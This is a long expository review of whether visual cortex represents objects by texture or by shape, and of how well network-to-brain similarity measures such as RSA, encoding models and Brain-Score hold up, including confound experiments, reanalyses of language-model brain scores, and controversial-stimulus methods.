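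Long, Yu and Konkle had already scanned people's brains while they looked at these texforms. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* summarises their finding that the regions responding more strongly to animals or to objects had the same large-scale layout for texforms as for ordinary pictures. The difference between responses to big and small things also remained. The cortex can therefore produce much of its map of animals and objects without the person recognising anything.

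Texforms keep coarse form as well as texture, so they do not show that texture produces the map. People can sort texforms into animals and manufactured objects at better than chance, and *Mid-level perceptual features contain early cues to animacy* finds that people do this using perceived curvature. The cortex could be using curvature too.

Long and Konkle tried to separate texture from outline by adding silhouettes and phase-scrambled pictures. Phase scrambling keeps the overall amount of detail at each scale and orientation but loses its alignment. The researchers showed the altered pictures to AlexNet instead of people, and calculated how much of the network's ability to predict occipitotemporal responses could be explained by its activity for each kind of picture. Texforms accounted for a substantial part. Silhouettes accounted for little in the early layers and overtook the phase-scrambled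 pictures only in the last layer. This suggests that texture contributes more than the outer contour to AlexNet's predictions. The evidence about the cortex is indirect, because the brain responses were to the ordinary pictures.

Colour is another cue that synthesised textures can preserve. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* describes images that match a photograph's statistics at different layers of a network, with features ranging from simple to complex. People could name the category of some objects from even the simplest versions. They did better with colour images than with greyscale ones, with natural objects than with artificial ones, and with broad categories than with narrow ones. People may therefore categorise synthesised textures partly by their colours.

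Texture statistics can also be measured in ordinary photographs. Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023), in *A Texture Statistics Encoding Model Reveals Hierarchical Feature Selectivity*, used 641 texture statistics to predict the fMRI responses of eight people who had each seen up to 10,000 photographs. The simpler statistics describe brightness and the amount of detail at each scale and orientation. The more complex ones describe how detail at one position, orientation or scale correlates with detail at another, which makes them sensitive to repeating patterns and to junctions between contours. The researchers also estimated which part of the picture affected the response of each voxel, the small block of tissue that fMRI measures as one unit.

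The model predicted responses throughout the visual cortex, including the areas for faces, bodies and places, but did best in the early and middle areas. The contribution of the complex statistics increased towards the higher areas on the underside and outer side of the brain. Henderson and colleagues take this as evidence that texture-like features are widespread in the cortex.

The model's success in a face area has another possible explanation. Faces have distinctive skin, eyes and contours, and therefore distinctive statistics, so the model could partly predict the area's responses even if the area detected only whole faces. Despite its name, the model can also capture some information about shape. Its statistics come from a limited window in a fixed part of the picture, so they can reflect what lies there, and contour junctions are as much a part of local shape as of texture.

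### Complex features in the wrong places

In 2022, Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner found a way to vary the complexity of an image's features independently of their arrangement. Like style transfer, their method adjusts a new image until its summed filter responses match those of a photograph. Matching only a network's early layers preserves simple features such as edges, while matching later layers also preserves complex ones such as parts of a face. Summing the responses over the whole image lets features end up anywhere, but summing them separately within small regions keeps features near their original positions.

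People could easily pick out the photograph of a real object among synthetic images that had similar complex features in the wrong places. Jagadeesh and Gardner built a model observer that used only fMRI responses from the category-selective areas, and it could not identify the real object. Noise does not explain this failure, because the same kind of observer could predict how well people sorted images into categories.

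The researchers call such a representation "texture-like", but they use the word differently from how it is used for a cat with elephant skin, where texture means the surface pattern. In their sense, a picture full of misplaced eyes and paws is texture-like, even though an eye has a shape. They found that the cortical responses, taken as they are, depend little on how the parts of an object fit together, which doesn't mean that the responses favour surface pattern over outline.

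The design complicates the comparison with people. Synthesised images contain distortions as well as misplaced parts, so people may have found the real object partly by looking for the picture without distortions. Networks trained on ImageNet also failed the test, but this is less surprising than the cortex's failure, because the method matched the images on features of such a network.

*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports recordings from the IT cortex of macaques looking at unfamiliar objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. Texture here means surface texture in the ordinary sense. Both shape and texture could be decoded from the responses, but texture could be decoded more accurately. The study then used the responses in a matching task like the one Tartaglini and colleagues gave to networks, with one candidate sharing the sample's shape and the other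 its texture. The responses consistently grouped objects by texture, about as strongly as deep networks did.

The recordings came directly from neurons, so the result does not depend on the link between blood flow and neural activity. The objects also belonged to no familiar category that could explain the grouping. But the textures may have differed from each other more than the shapes did. That would favour texture even in a system with no general preference, just as clearer shapes favoured shape in the standard conflict images.

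IT's texture signals also correspond to what people see. Zhivago and Arun (2014), in *Texture discriminability in monkey inferotemporal cortex predicts human texture perception*, found that textures people can easily tell apart produce distinct patterns of activity in monkey IT. This suggests that perception uses these signals rather than discarding them.

### Letting neurons choose the picture

All these experiments test properties that someone chose in advance. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, instead let neurons in two macaques guide the creation of images. They used two image generators. DeePSim produces mostly textured patterns without coherent objects, and BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects. The procedure had four steps:

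1. Choose a recording site and show the monkey a mixture of images from both generators, each for a tenth of a second.
2. Score every image by how strongly the neurons at the site fired.
3. Have a search algorithm use the scores to propose new images, separately for each generator.
4. Repeat, so that the images from each generator come to drive the site as strongly as possible.

A run succeeded if the firing rate clearly rose above its starting level. The table gives the results for V1, V4 (an intermediate area) and posterior IT.

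| Area | Successful runs, texture-like generator | Successful runs, object-like generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The final texture-like images also drove V1 and V4 more strongly than the final object-like ones. In posterior IT, the two kinds of image were about equally effective. When both runs succeeded there, the search took an average of 17.7 rounds with the object-like generator and 22.3 with the texture-like one.

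Wang and Ponce conclude that neurons in posterior IT respond to local features that can occur in many objects, so the two generators' equal success there is not evidence that the neurons recognise whole objects. At one site, the texture-like generator produced a brown curved surface, and the object-like generator produced a birdlike creature on grass whose neck had a similar curved edge. The neurons fired about equally to both. To look for shared parts more generally, Wang and Ponce mapped which regions of each image best predicted the firing. The two maps from a single site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites. The overlap is small, but it is hard to explain if the two images drove the site for unrelated reasons.

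In posterior IT, the texture-like images produced the stronger response between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and the object-like images produced the stronger response from about 110 milliseconds. This reversal, which is too fast for fMRI to measure, did not occur in V4.

The generators are imperfect stand-ins for texture and shape. They differ in architecture and training, and DeePSim has 4,096 adjustable dimensions while BigGAN has 256. DeePSim can also reconstruct arbitrary photographs more faithfully. Wang and Ponce point out that if DeePSim were just easier to steer, it should have had the advantage in every area, but it did not in posterior IT. This makes a purely technical explanation less likely, but it does not establish which property matters. A realistic bird has both feathers and a bird's outline, and the experiment did not vary them separately.

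### Why people still answer by shape

People usually follow shape when it conflicts with texture, yet recordings from the ventral pathway show responses that group objects by texture or depend little on how their parts are arranged. Some of this contrast comes from different meanings of "texture". Representing an object's parts without their arrangement could still be enough to name many objects, since people lost little accuracy on the coarsely shuffled pictures of Burgert and colleagues. It is still unclear why people can find a real object among rearranged parts when the model observer cannot, and why responses in monkey IT group objects by their surfaces.

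The usual explanation is that later stages extract shape from a mixed representation. Suppose that a group of neurons signals shape as +1 or −1 and texture as +3 or −3. The sample, a cat with fur, is (shape +1, texture +3). A cat with elephant skin is (+1, −3), 6 units away from the sample, and an elephant with fur is (−1, +3), only 2 units away. A comparison that weights the signals equally will match the sample with the elephant with fur. If a later stage multiplies the shape signal by four, the elephant with fur is 8 units away and the cat with elephant skin is still 6, so the match is now by shape, even though the original neurons have not changed.

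Some evidence suggests that such a stage would receive enough shape information to use. Shape was decodable from monkey IT, and when Jagadeesh and Gardner reweighted the fMRI responses for particular images, the result became more selective for the natural arrangement of features. But this is a weak test of the explanation, because a later stage could in principle extract anything decodable, so almost any result except a complete absence of shape information would fit. To confirm the explanation, someone would have to find a later stage that groups the same pictures by shape and show that its activity predicts people's answers.

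Nobody has yet identified that stage. The prefrontal area that Bracci and Op de Beeck tested, a natural candidate, contained category information but no shape information. Freud, Culham and colleagues (2017), in *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways*, found that sensitivity to shape rises after the early visual cortex and then falls in areas further forward. Perhaps later areas extract the category "cat" directly from a mixture of features, without first representing the cat's shape separately.

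"Later" could also mean a later moment in the same area. Wang and Ponce recorded responses from posterior IT that came to favour object-like images within about a tenth of a second. People saw the conflict images for twice that long, so a similar change would have had time to begin. An fMRI response spreads over several seconds and would combine the early and late preferences.

The ventral pathway might instead receive information about shape from the dorsal pathway, which runs from the visual cortex to the parietal lobe and is best known for guiding action. Freud and colleagues found that the dorsal pathway's posterior regions respond to basic properties of shape even in objects that people cannot recognise. According to *Temporal asymmetries and interactions between dorsal and ventral visual pathways*, some parietal regions are selective for the arrangement of an object's parts and appear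 to influence how the ventral pathway represents the object. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* (2026) reports that simple geometric shapes produce less ventral activity and more dorsal activity than other kinds of picture. If the dorsal pathway supplies global shape, recordings from the ventral pathway alone would underestimate how much of it the whole brain represents.

The coarse resolution of fMRI can also hide sensitivity to shape. If one neuron fires only for round animals and another only for long animals, each depends on shape, but a voxel containing both responds to all the animals and seems insensitive to shape. Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, tested this kind of possibility by showing Bracci and Op de Beeck's 54 pictures to three patients who had electrodes in the lateral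 occipital cortex because of epilepsy.

Of 237 sites that responded to the pictures, 39 were selective for shape alone and 8 for category alone. At 114 sites, the effect of shape depended on the category. In all four patches of cortex, the overall patterns of activity reflected similarity of shape but not of category. A linear classifier could still decode the category from every patch, even when the researchers trained it on some shapes and tested it on others, though it was less accurate in two of the patches. Bougou and colleagues suggest that many of the combined effects of shape and category came from small differences in shape or texture between objects of the same type, such as the owl and the grapes. So a category signal in fMRI may come from neurons that are not tuned to categories.

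Neurons that prefer texture may be similarly mixed with neurons that prefer shape. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) distinguishes both kinds in macaque V4, and a voxel would average them wherever they lie close together. The coarseness of voxels cannot explain the monkey results, which came from neurons. Their weakness as evidence for the puzzle is that they compare monkeys' neurons with people's choices. If monkeys match these objects by texture, their IT cortex agrees with their behaviour and needs no later correction.

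Differences in task may also matter. Participants in Lescroart and colleagues' study only had to look at a small square and try to understand each scene, those in Henderson and colleagues' study reported whether they had seen a photograph before, and those in Bracci and Op de Beeck's compared real-world sizes. In a conflict test, people have to name an object. *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (Jagadeesh, 2022) proposes that the visual cortex supplies a varied set of features, and that attention and task engagement select and combine the ones perception needs. On that view, a person's cortical activity could look texture-like during passive viewing but emphasise shape when they have to name the object. Scanning the same people while they judge the shape of some conflict images and the texture of others from the same set would show how far the task changes the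 representation.

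## Comparing models with brains on natural stimuli

Neuroscientists use artificial networks as models of the visual cortex. They show the same pictures to a network and to a person or monkey, then score how closely the network's internal activity matches the brain's. Networks trained only to label photographs get high scores, and many researchers have concluded that these networks recognise objects much as brains do. But if every cat in the pictures has both a cat's outline and fur, a network that responds to fur can match a brain that responds to outlines.

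### Two kinds of score

One kind of score comes from an encoding model that predicts a neuron's responses from a weighted sum of the units in one network layer. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to pictures not used to fit the weights. A layer can have thousands of units, so their weighted sum may predict the neuron well even if the individual units don't resemble it. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues started in 2018, ranks networks partly by how well they predict recordings from monkey V1, V2, V4 and IT in this way.

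The other common method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Bracci and Op de Beeck used to compare brain activity with people's judgements of shape and category. For each system, researchers make a table of how much its patterns of activity differ between every pair of pictures, then correlate the two tables. The tables are the same size whatever the researchers recorded, so RSA can compare a network's units with single neurons or fMRI voxels. However, the tables show only how large the differences are, not which property of the pictures caused them.

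A small example shows how both scores can mislead. Suppose a network reduces each picture to one number, the roundness of the outline, and a patch of cortex reduces it to another, the furriness of the surface. For a cat, a dog, a hammer and a spanner, the network's numbers are 9, 8, 2 and 1, and the cortex's are 7, 9, 0 and 1. The table shows the difference between the two pictures in each pair, first for ordinary pictures and then for pictures in which the dog and the hammer have swapped surfaces.

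| Pair of outlines | Network (outline) | Cortex (fur), ordinary pictures | Cortex (fur), surfaces exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Cat and hammer | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Cat and spanner | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Dog and hammer | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Dog and spanner | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Hammer and spanner | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The RSA score for the ordinary pictures is 0.87, even though neither system responds to the other's cue. A linear encoding model also fails to expose the mismatch, because the network's four numbers have a correlation of 0.94 with the cortex's. Swapping two surfaces lowers the RSA score to −0.52 and the encoding model's correlation to −0.06.

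### Planting a confound

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call the first result a mimic effect and the change between sets of pictures a modulation effect. In their example, one system responds only to how surfaces reflect light and another responds only to global shape. The two match on a set of pictures in which glossy balloons resemble light bulbs in both respects and dogs resemble light bulbs in neither.

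They then produced the effect in trained networks. They trained a VGG-16 normally on small photographs in ten categories and measured how far apart it placed the categories. Next, they chose ten pixel positions whose distances from one another followed the same pattern, and assigned one to each category. They trained a second network on the same pictures, with a single pixel added to each at its category's position. This network classified pictures perfectly when they contained the added pixel and was near chance when they didn't, so it had learned nothing useful about the objects. Yet on test pictures with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the distances between the pixels did not follow the normal network's pattern.

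Dujmović and colleagues used the same method with brain data. They took pictures that other researchers had shown to macaques and added a small patch whose position depended on the category. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' IT responses as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures. The monkeys had never seen the patches, so a model can score highly without using the same cue as the brain. But the researchers had used the monkeys' own responses to choose the patch positions, so such a match might be very rare in practice.

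Their last experiment addresses that doubt. In a well-known set of pictures of faces, bodies, animals and objects, they placed the pixels according to the category tree alone, with those for animate things close together and those for faces closer still. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human IT responses as well as normal networks did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. In photographs, many cues follow the same tree, since a cat resembles a dog more than an aeroplane in outline, surface and colour, and any one of these cues could produce a similar table. Dujmović and colleagues do not claim to have found the cue behind any published score, and they think RSA is useful when researchers compare a brain's table with one derived from a definite hypothesis.

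### When the right answer is known

Researchers can't check a model's score against the brain's true mechanism, but they can replace the brain with a system they understand. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used six networks with different architectures as stand-ins for the brain. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of one network, treated them as neurons, and tested which of the six architectures predicted them best. The correct architecture was always among the candidates, usually as a copy trained from a different random seed, and the recordings contained no noise.

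Regression gave the right architecture the highest score for most layers, but for several layers of three networks it scored another architecture higher. For example, some layers of ResNet-18 scored as most similar to CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections, which feed activity back into earlier steps of the computation. A neuroscientist with the same scores would have wrongly concluded that the system had such connections. Centred kernel alignment, a close relative of RSA, always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes by a small margin.

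Han and colleagues also scored networks against real recordings from monkeys. The standard deviation of the scores across networks was only 0.016 in IT and 0.023 in V4. AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. This comparison is loose, because recorded neurons and simulated units differ in noise and number. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, an earlier study of human visual cortex, similarly found that all the architectures it tested did equally well once trained and fitted to the brain data.

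These failures concern architecture rather than cues. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that architecture affected shape preference less than how the training pictures were prepared, so two architectures trained on ImageNet may well use the same cues. If so, a score that doesn't separate them could still separate a network that uses shape from one that uses texture. The pixel experiments are the only equivalent of Han and colleagues' test on networks that share an architecture and whose cues are known, and the scores failed in those experiments.

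Photographs and rendered objects were better for identifying the architecture than images of texture and noise, even in early layers. But each set of photographs or rendered objects had at least 3,000 images, while there were only 135 images of texture and noise, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a similar test with a simulated zebrafish, whose wiring the researchers knew because they had specified it. An automated search found models that predicted the simulated neurons' activity extremely well on ordinary test data but failed on unfamiliar stimuli because they had learned statistical shortcuts. Giving the search information about the wiring was enough for it to recover the mechanism. The paper recommends that researchers who model real recordings use such information and also test their models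 on unfamiliar stimuli.

### Whether texture explains the match

Texture is an obvious candidate for a companion cue that could produce the match between networks and the visual cortex, since both networks and some cortical responses group objects by their surfaces. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) argues that texture does produce the match. It starts by noting that networks that recognise objects more accurately don't reliably predict the brain better. They should, if networks predict the brain because both recognise objects in the same way.

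An earlier experiment shows how to test the idea. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) from 57 people. They saw 200 photographs, a texture synthesised from each photograph, and a version of each photograph showing the object without its background. Each image appeared 20 times, for a tenth of a second each time. The researchers calculated a table of differences from 22 electrodes at the back of the head and fitted the tables from five networks to it. They then scored the fit on 100 images and 15 people they had held out.

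When people looked at the photographs, the networks' features for those photographs predicted the EEG only slightly better than their features for the textures, in which nobody could recognise an object. The networks predicted the EEG best when people looked at the textures. Both results held for all five networks, including a vision transformer. Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict the EEG largely because both networks and people are sensitive to texture.

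The design does not fully support that conclusion. A texture made from a photograph also keeps its colours and much of its fine detail, and either could account for the prediction. The object-only pictures still showed the animal's fur, so no condition removed texture while keeping shape. Separating texture from shape would have required pictures with the same outlines but different surfaces. The textures also came from VGG-19, a network of the same general kind as most of those tested, so they preserve the features such networks respond to.

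de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, found no connection between a CNN's Brain-Score and how closely its texture representations match human perception. If sensitivity to texture made a network resemble the brain, we would expect the best-scoring networks to represent textures more as people do. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* attributes the match between deep networks and EEG to the separation of a scene into its parts.

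*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) found evidence for a more conceptual match. It broke down the similarities between objects in 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions and counted how often each one recurred. Dimensions shared by many models depended more on what the pictures meant than dimensions found in only one model did. Models with more of the shared dimensions also better predicted monkey IT responses and human similarity judgements. This is hard to reconcile with a pure texture account, but it is still a correlation across models, and in natural pictures a dimension such as "animal" is correlated with fur and curved outlines.

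### Sentence length and position

Language models have produced similar results. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, accounted for all the explainable variance in one set of brain recordings. They took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, may be optimised to predict the next word. Even untrained models predicted brain recordings surprisingly well, which suggested to them that the transformer architecture itself has something in common with the brain.

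Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings. Their main dataset contains two experiments, in which nine and six participants read passages of three or four sentences, with one fMRI scan after each sentence. The original analysis assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so the test set could contain the second sentence of a passage whose first and third sentences were in the training set. Brain signals recorded a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading, so a model can predict the second scan just by representing which passage the sentence belongs to.

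To measure how much this matters, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no information about language. It gave neighbouring sentences in a passage similar values and every passage its own pattern. With random assignment, these features predicted the brain better than GPT2-XL did. The researchers then calculated how much of the language model's success the simple features could account for:

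share accounted for = 1 − (*R*²<sub>both</sub> − *R*²<sub>simple</sub>) / *R*²<sub>language model</sub>

Here *R*² is the proportion of variance explained on held-out data. If the language model explains 10%, the simple features 8% and both together 11%, the language model adds only 3 points to the simple features. The simple features therefore account for the other 7 of its 10 points, or 70%. The measured shares were 81.5% in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. Keeping whole passages together instead almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the old and new scores.

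The researchers used whole passages for the rest of the analysis. A sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for everything that the untrained GPT2-XL had predicted. Adding the untrained model to these two features made the average prediction slightly worse, and it did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel after correction for multiple tests. The untrained model's activity reflects sentence length because one of its early operations makes the average activity for each word positive. The researchers added up the activity for all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences produced larger totals. The activity also reflects position because the model adds a fixed code for each place in the text.

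For the trained GPT2-XL, length, position and the meanings of individual words out of context explained most of the score. Word senses and sentence structure added a little. In 2025, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the analysis to more models and datasets. They reported that position and word rate (the number of words a person hears or reads in a given time) could predict brain responses about as well as trained language models.

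The finding about random assignment is the most damaging of these, because it concerns an error in the test. The other results need more careful interpretation. Word meanings are part of language, so a model that matches the brain through them shares something relevant with it, though much less than a method of understanding sentences. Sentence length is a confound in studies of grammar, but longer sentences also require more processing. A high share for the simple features shows only that the prediction doesn't need the language model's richer features, and the brain may still use something like them.

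Supporters of the comparison can cite a 2024 experiment by Greta Tuckute and colleagues, who fitted an encoding model based on GPT2-XL to brain responses to 1,000 sentences. They then used the model to find new sentences that it predicted would produce very strong or very weak responses. The new sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data had not been used for fitting. Sentence length cannot explain this success, because every sentence used for fitting had six words. However, the sentences that produced strong responses also tended to be unusual, so the model may have succeeded by detecting surprising wording.

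Later work confirms the match but raises doubts about what it shows. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted fMRI responses to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Neither word predictability nor how much each layer compresses its input reproduced the pattern of scores across layers, which counts against two popular explanations of the match. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) adds that vision researchers can check whether a network's early layers match early visual areas. The stages of language processing in the brain are much less certain, so there is no agreed standard for a successful match.

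Minimal pairs such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" avoid several of these confounds, because both sentences have the same words and length. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports an fMRI study suggesting that language models and brains organise meanings quite differently when the meaning depends on word order.

### Benchmarks or experiments

Jeffrey Bowers, one of Dujmović's co-authors, led the broadest criticism of these scores in a 2023 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Bowers and colleagues argue that predicting responses to natural images doesn't test any hypothesis about which features produce the predictions. They say networks explain almost none of the results from decades of psychology experiments that vary one property and hold others fixed. The preference for texture is one of their examples. They want modellers to explain such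 experiments instead of competing for the highest score.

James DiCarlo, Schrimpf and others replied in the same journal. They objected that Bowers and colleagues had rejected the leading models without offering better ones, and that building a separate model for each phenomenon would fragment the field. They argued that a model of vision should accept any image and predict what the brain and the person will do, and that everyone should test such models on the same public benchmarks. They thought those benchmarks could include psychological experiments, and said the Brain-Score community was adding new comparisons with people. In another reply, Golan, Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failures of today's networks are evidence against those particular networks but not against the general approach.

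Carvalho and Lampinen's review gives an example of how a model that accepts any image can help explain conflicting results. For years, researchers disagreed about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a region best known for its role in memory, to pick the odd one out among complex objects. Some studies found that damage to the region impaired this ability and others didn't. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through pretrained CNNs. People needed the region for the pictures where the network's features weren't enough to find the odd one out, but not for the others. Carvalho and Lampinen conclude that "complex" had been too vague, because experimenters had applied it to both kinds of picture. The network's features could be used to separate the two kinds, which a verbal theory could not have done.

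The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Neither camp objects to running controlled experiments on networks, and *MindSet* (2024) offers a toolbox of key psychological experiments for that purpose. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues likewise recommend keeping RSA but using it on images that researchers have altered for theoretical reasons. The camps still disagree about how much weight to give existing scores on natural images, and on that question the pixel experiments and the reanalysis of the language data support Bowers.

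Adding experiments to a benchmark also helps only if readers look at the separate results. If a benchmark averages nine tests on natural images and one cue-conflict test, a network that scores 0.50 on all ten has the same average as one that scores 0.55 on each natural-image test and 0.05 on the cue-conflict test. But the second network almost never answers as people do when the cues disagree.

In ordinary pictures, an object's apparent position matches its position on the retina, so a neuron that signals position could be signalling either. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, separated the two with the motion aftereffect, an illusion in which watching movement for a while shifts the apparent position of whatever is seen next. Position signals in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex shifted in the same way as people's reports, although the image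 had not changed. Feedforward, recurrent and video networks all encoded position accurately, but none showed the shift. A test using only ordinary pictures would have found that the networks and IT both represent position, but would have missed this difference.

The second experiment, reported by Kar (2026) in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, disrupted how objects looked but preserved how they moved. People and monkey IT still did well, while most video-recognition networks did poorly. Networks trained to predict how a scene will develop did much better and also matched IT most closely. In IT, early responses depended mainly on appearance, while later ones followed motion regardless of appearance. No network reproduced this change.

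### Making models disagree

An experimenter who makes a cat with elephant skin has to suspect in advance that texture matters. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed a method that doesn't require such a guess. They synthesise *controversial stimuli*, inputs on which two models give different answers with high confidence. With two models that recognise handwritten digits, the procedure is as follows:

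1. Choose a different answer for each model, for example "3" for model A and "7" for model B.
2. Start with an image of random noise and calculate how far the models disagree in the chosen way:

   disagreement = min(*p<sub>A</sub>*(3), 1 − *p<sub>A</sub>*(7), *p<sub>B</sub>*(7), 1 − *p<sub>B</sub>*(3))

Here *p<sub>A</sub>*(3) is the probability model A gives to a 3 being present, and so on.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that increases this number, and repeat until both models are confident.
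4. Show the image to people, ask how likely each digit is to be present, and see which model's answers are closer to theirs.

Taking the minimum keeps the procedure from choosing an image for which only one model gives its target digit a high probability. If A gives "3" a probability of 0.95 but B gives "7" only 0.20, the disagreement is at most 0.20. People can also report seeing both digits or neither, in which case both models are wrong.

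Controversial digits separated the models clearly, whereas ordinary digits hardly distinguish good models because nearly all of them give the same answers as people. The model that best predicted people's judgements of digits learns how images of each digit are generated, then classifies a new image by finding which digit could best have produced it. For small photographs of objects, the best model was a hybrid that learns both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are. Both models beat networks that learn only to classify, but no model fully predicted people's answers.

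Golan and other colleagues extended the method to language in 2023. Because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, the team replaced whole words or searched a collection of text to find pairs of sentences where two models disagreed about which was more probable. One pair was "That is the narrative we have been sold" and "This is the week you have been dying". People judged the first more natural, and GPT-2, an earlier and smaller relative of today's chatbots, gave it a higher probability, but BERT gave the second a higher probability. Of nine models, GPT-2 matched people's judgments most often, though it also made clear errors.

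Researchers can apply the same idea to brain recordings. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* started with 16 images of noise and adjusted them until the 12 layers of a CNN produced RSA tables that were as different as possible. Sets of 16 natural photographs gave much more similar tables, so a brain area's table for photographs will tend to match many layers at once. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which models had to synthesise images that set the firing of monkeys' neurons to chosen levels. Leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well differed in how well they controlled it.

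Controversial stimuli can separate only the models included in the comparison. If two networks both rely on fur and differ only in how well they tolerate noise, the procedure will produce noisy images that the networks classify differently, and people's answers will agree more with those of the more tolerant network. The test won't show that both networks ignore the outline, because this never makes their answers differ. Adding a network that relies on outlines would reveal the problem, but researchers would have to build one first.
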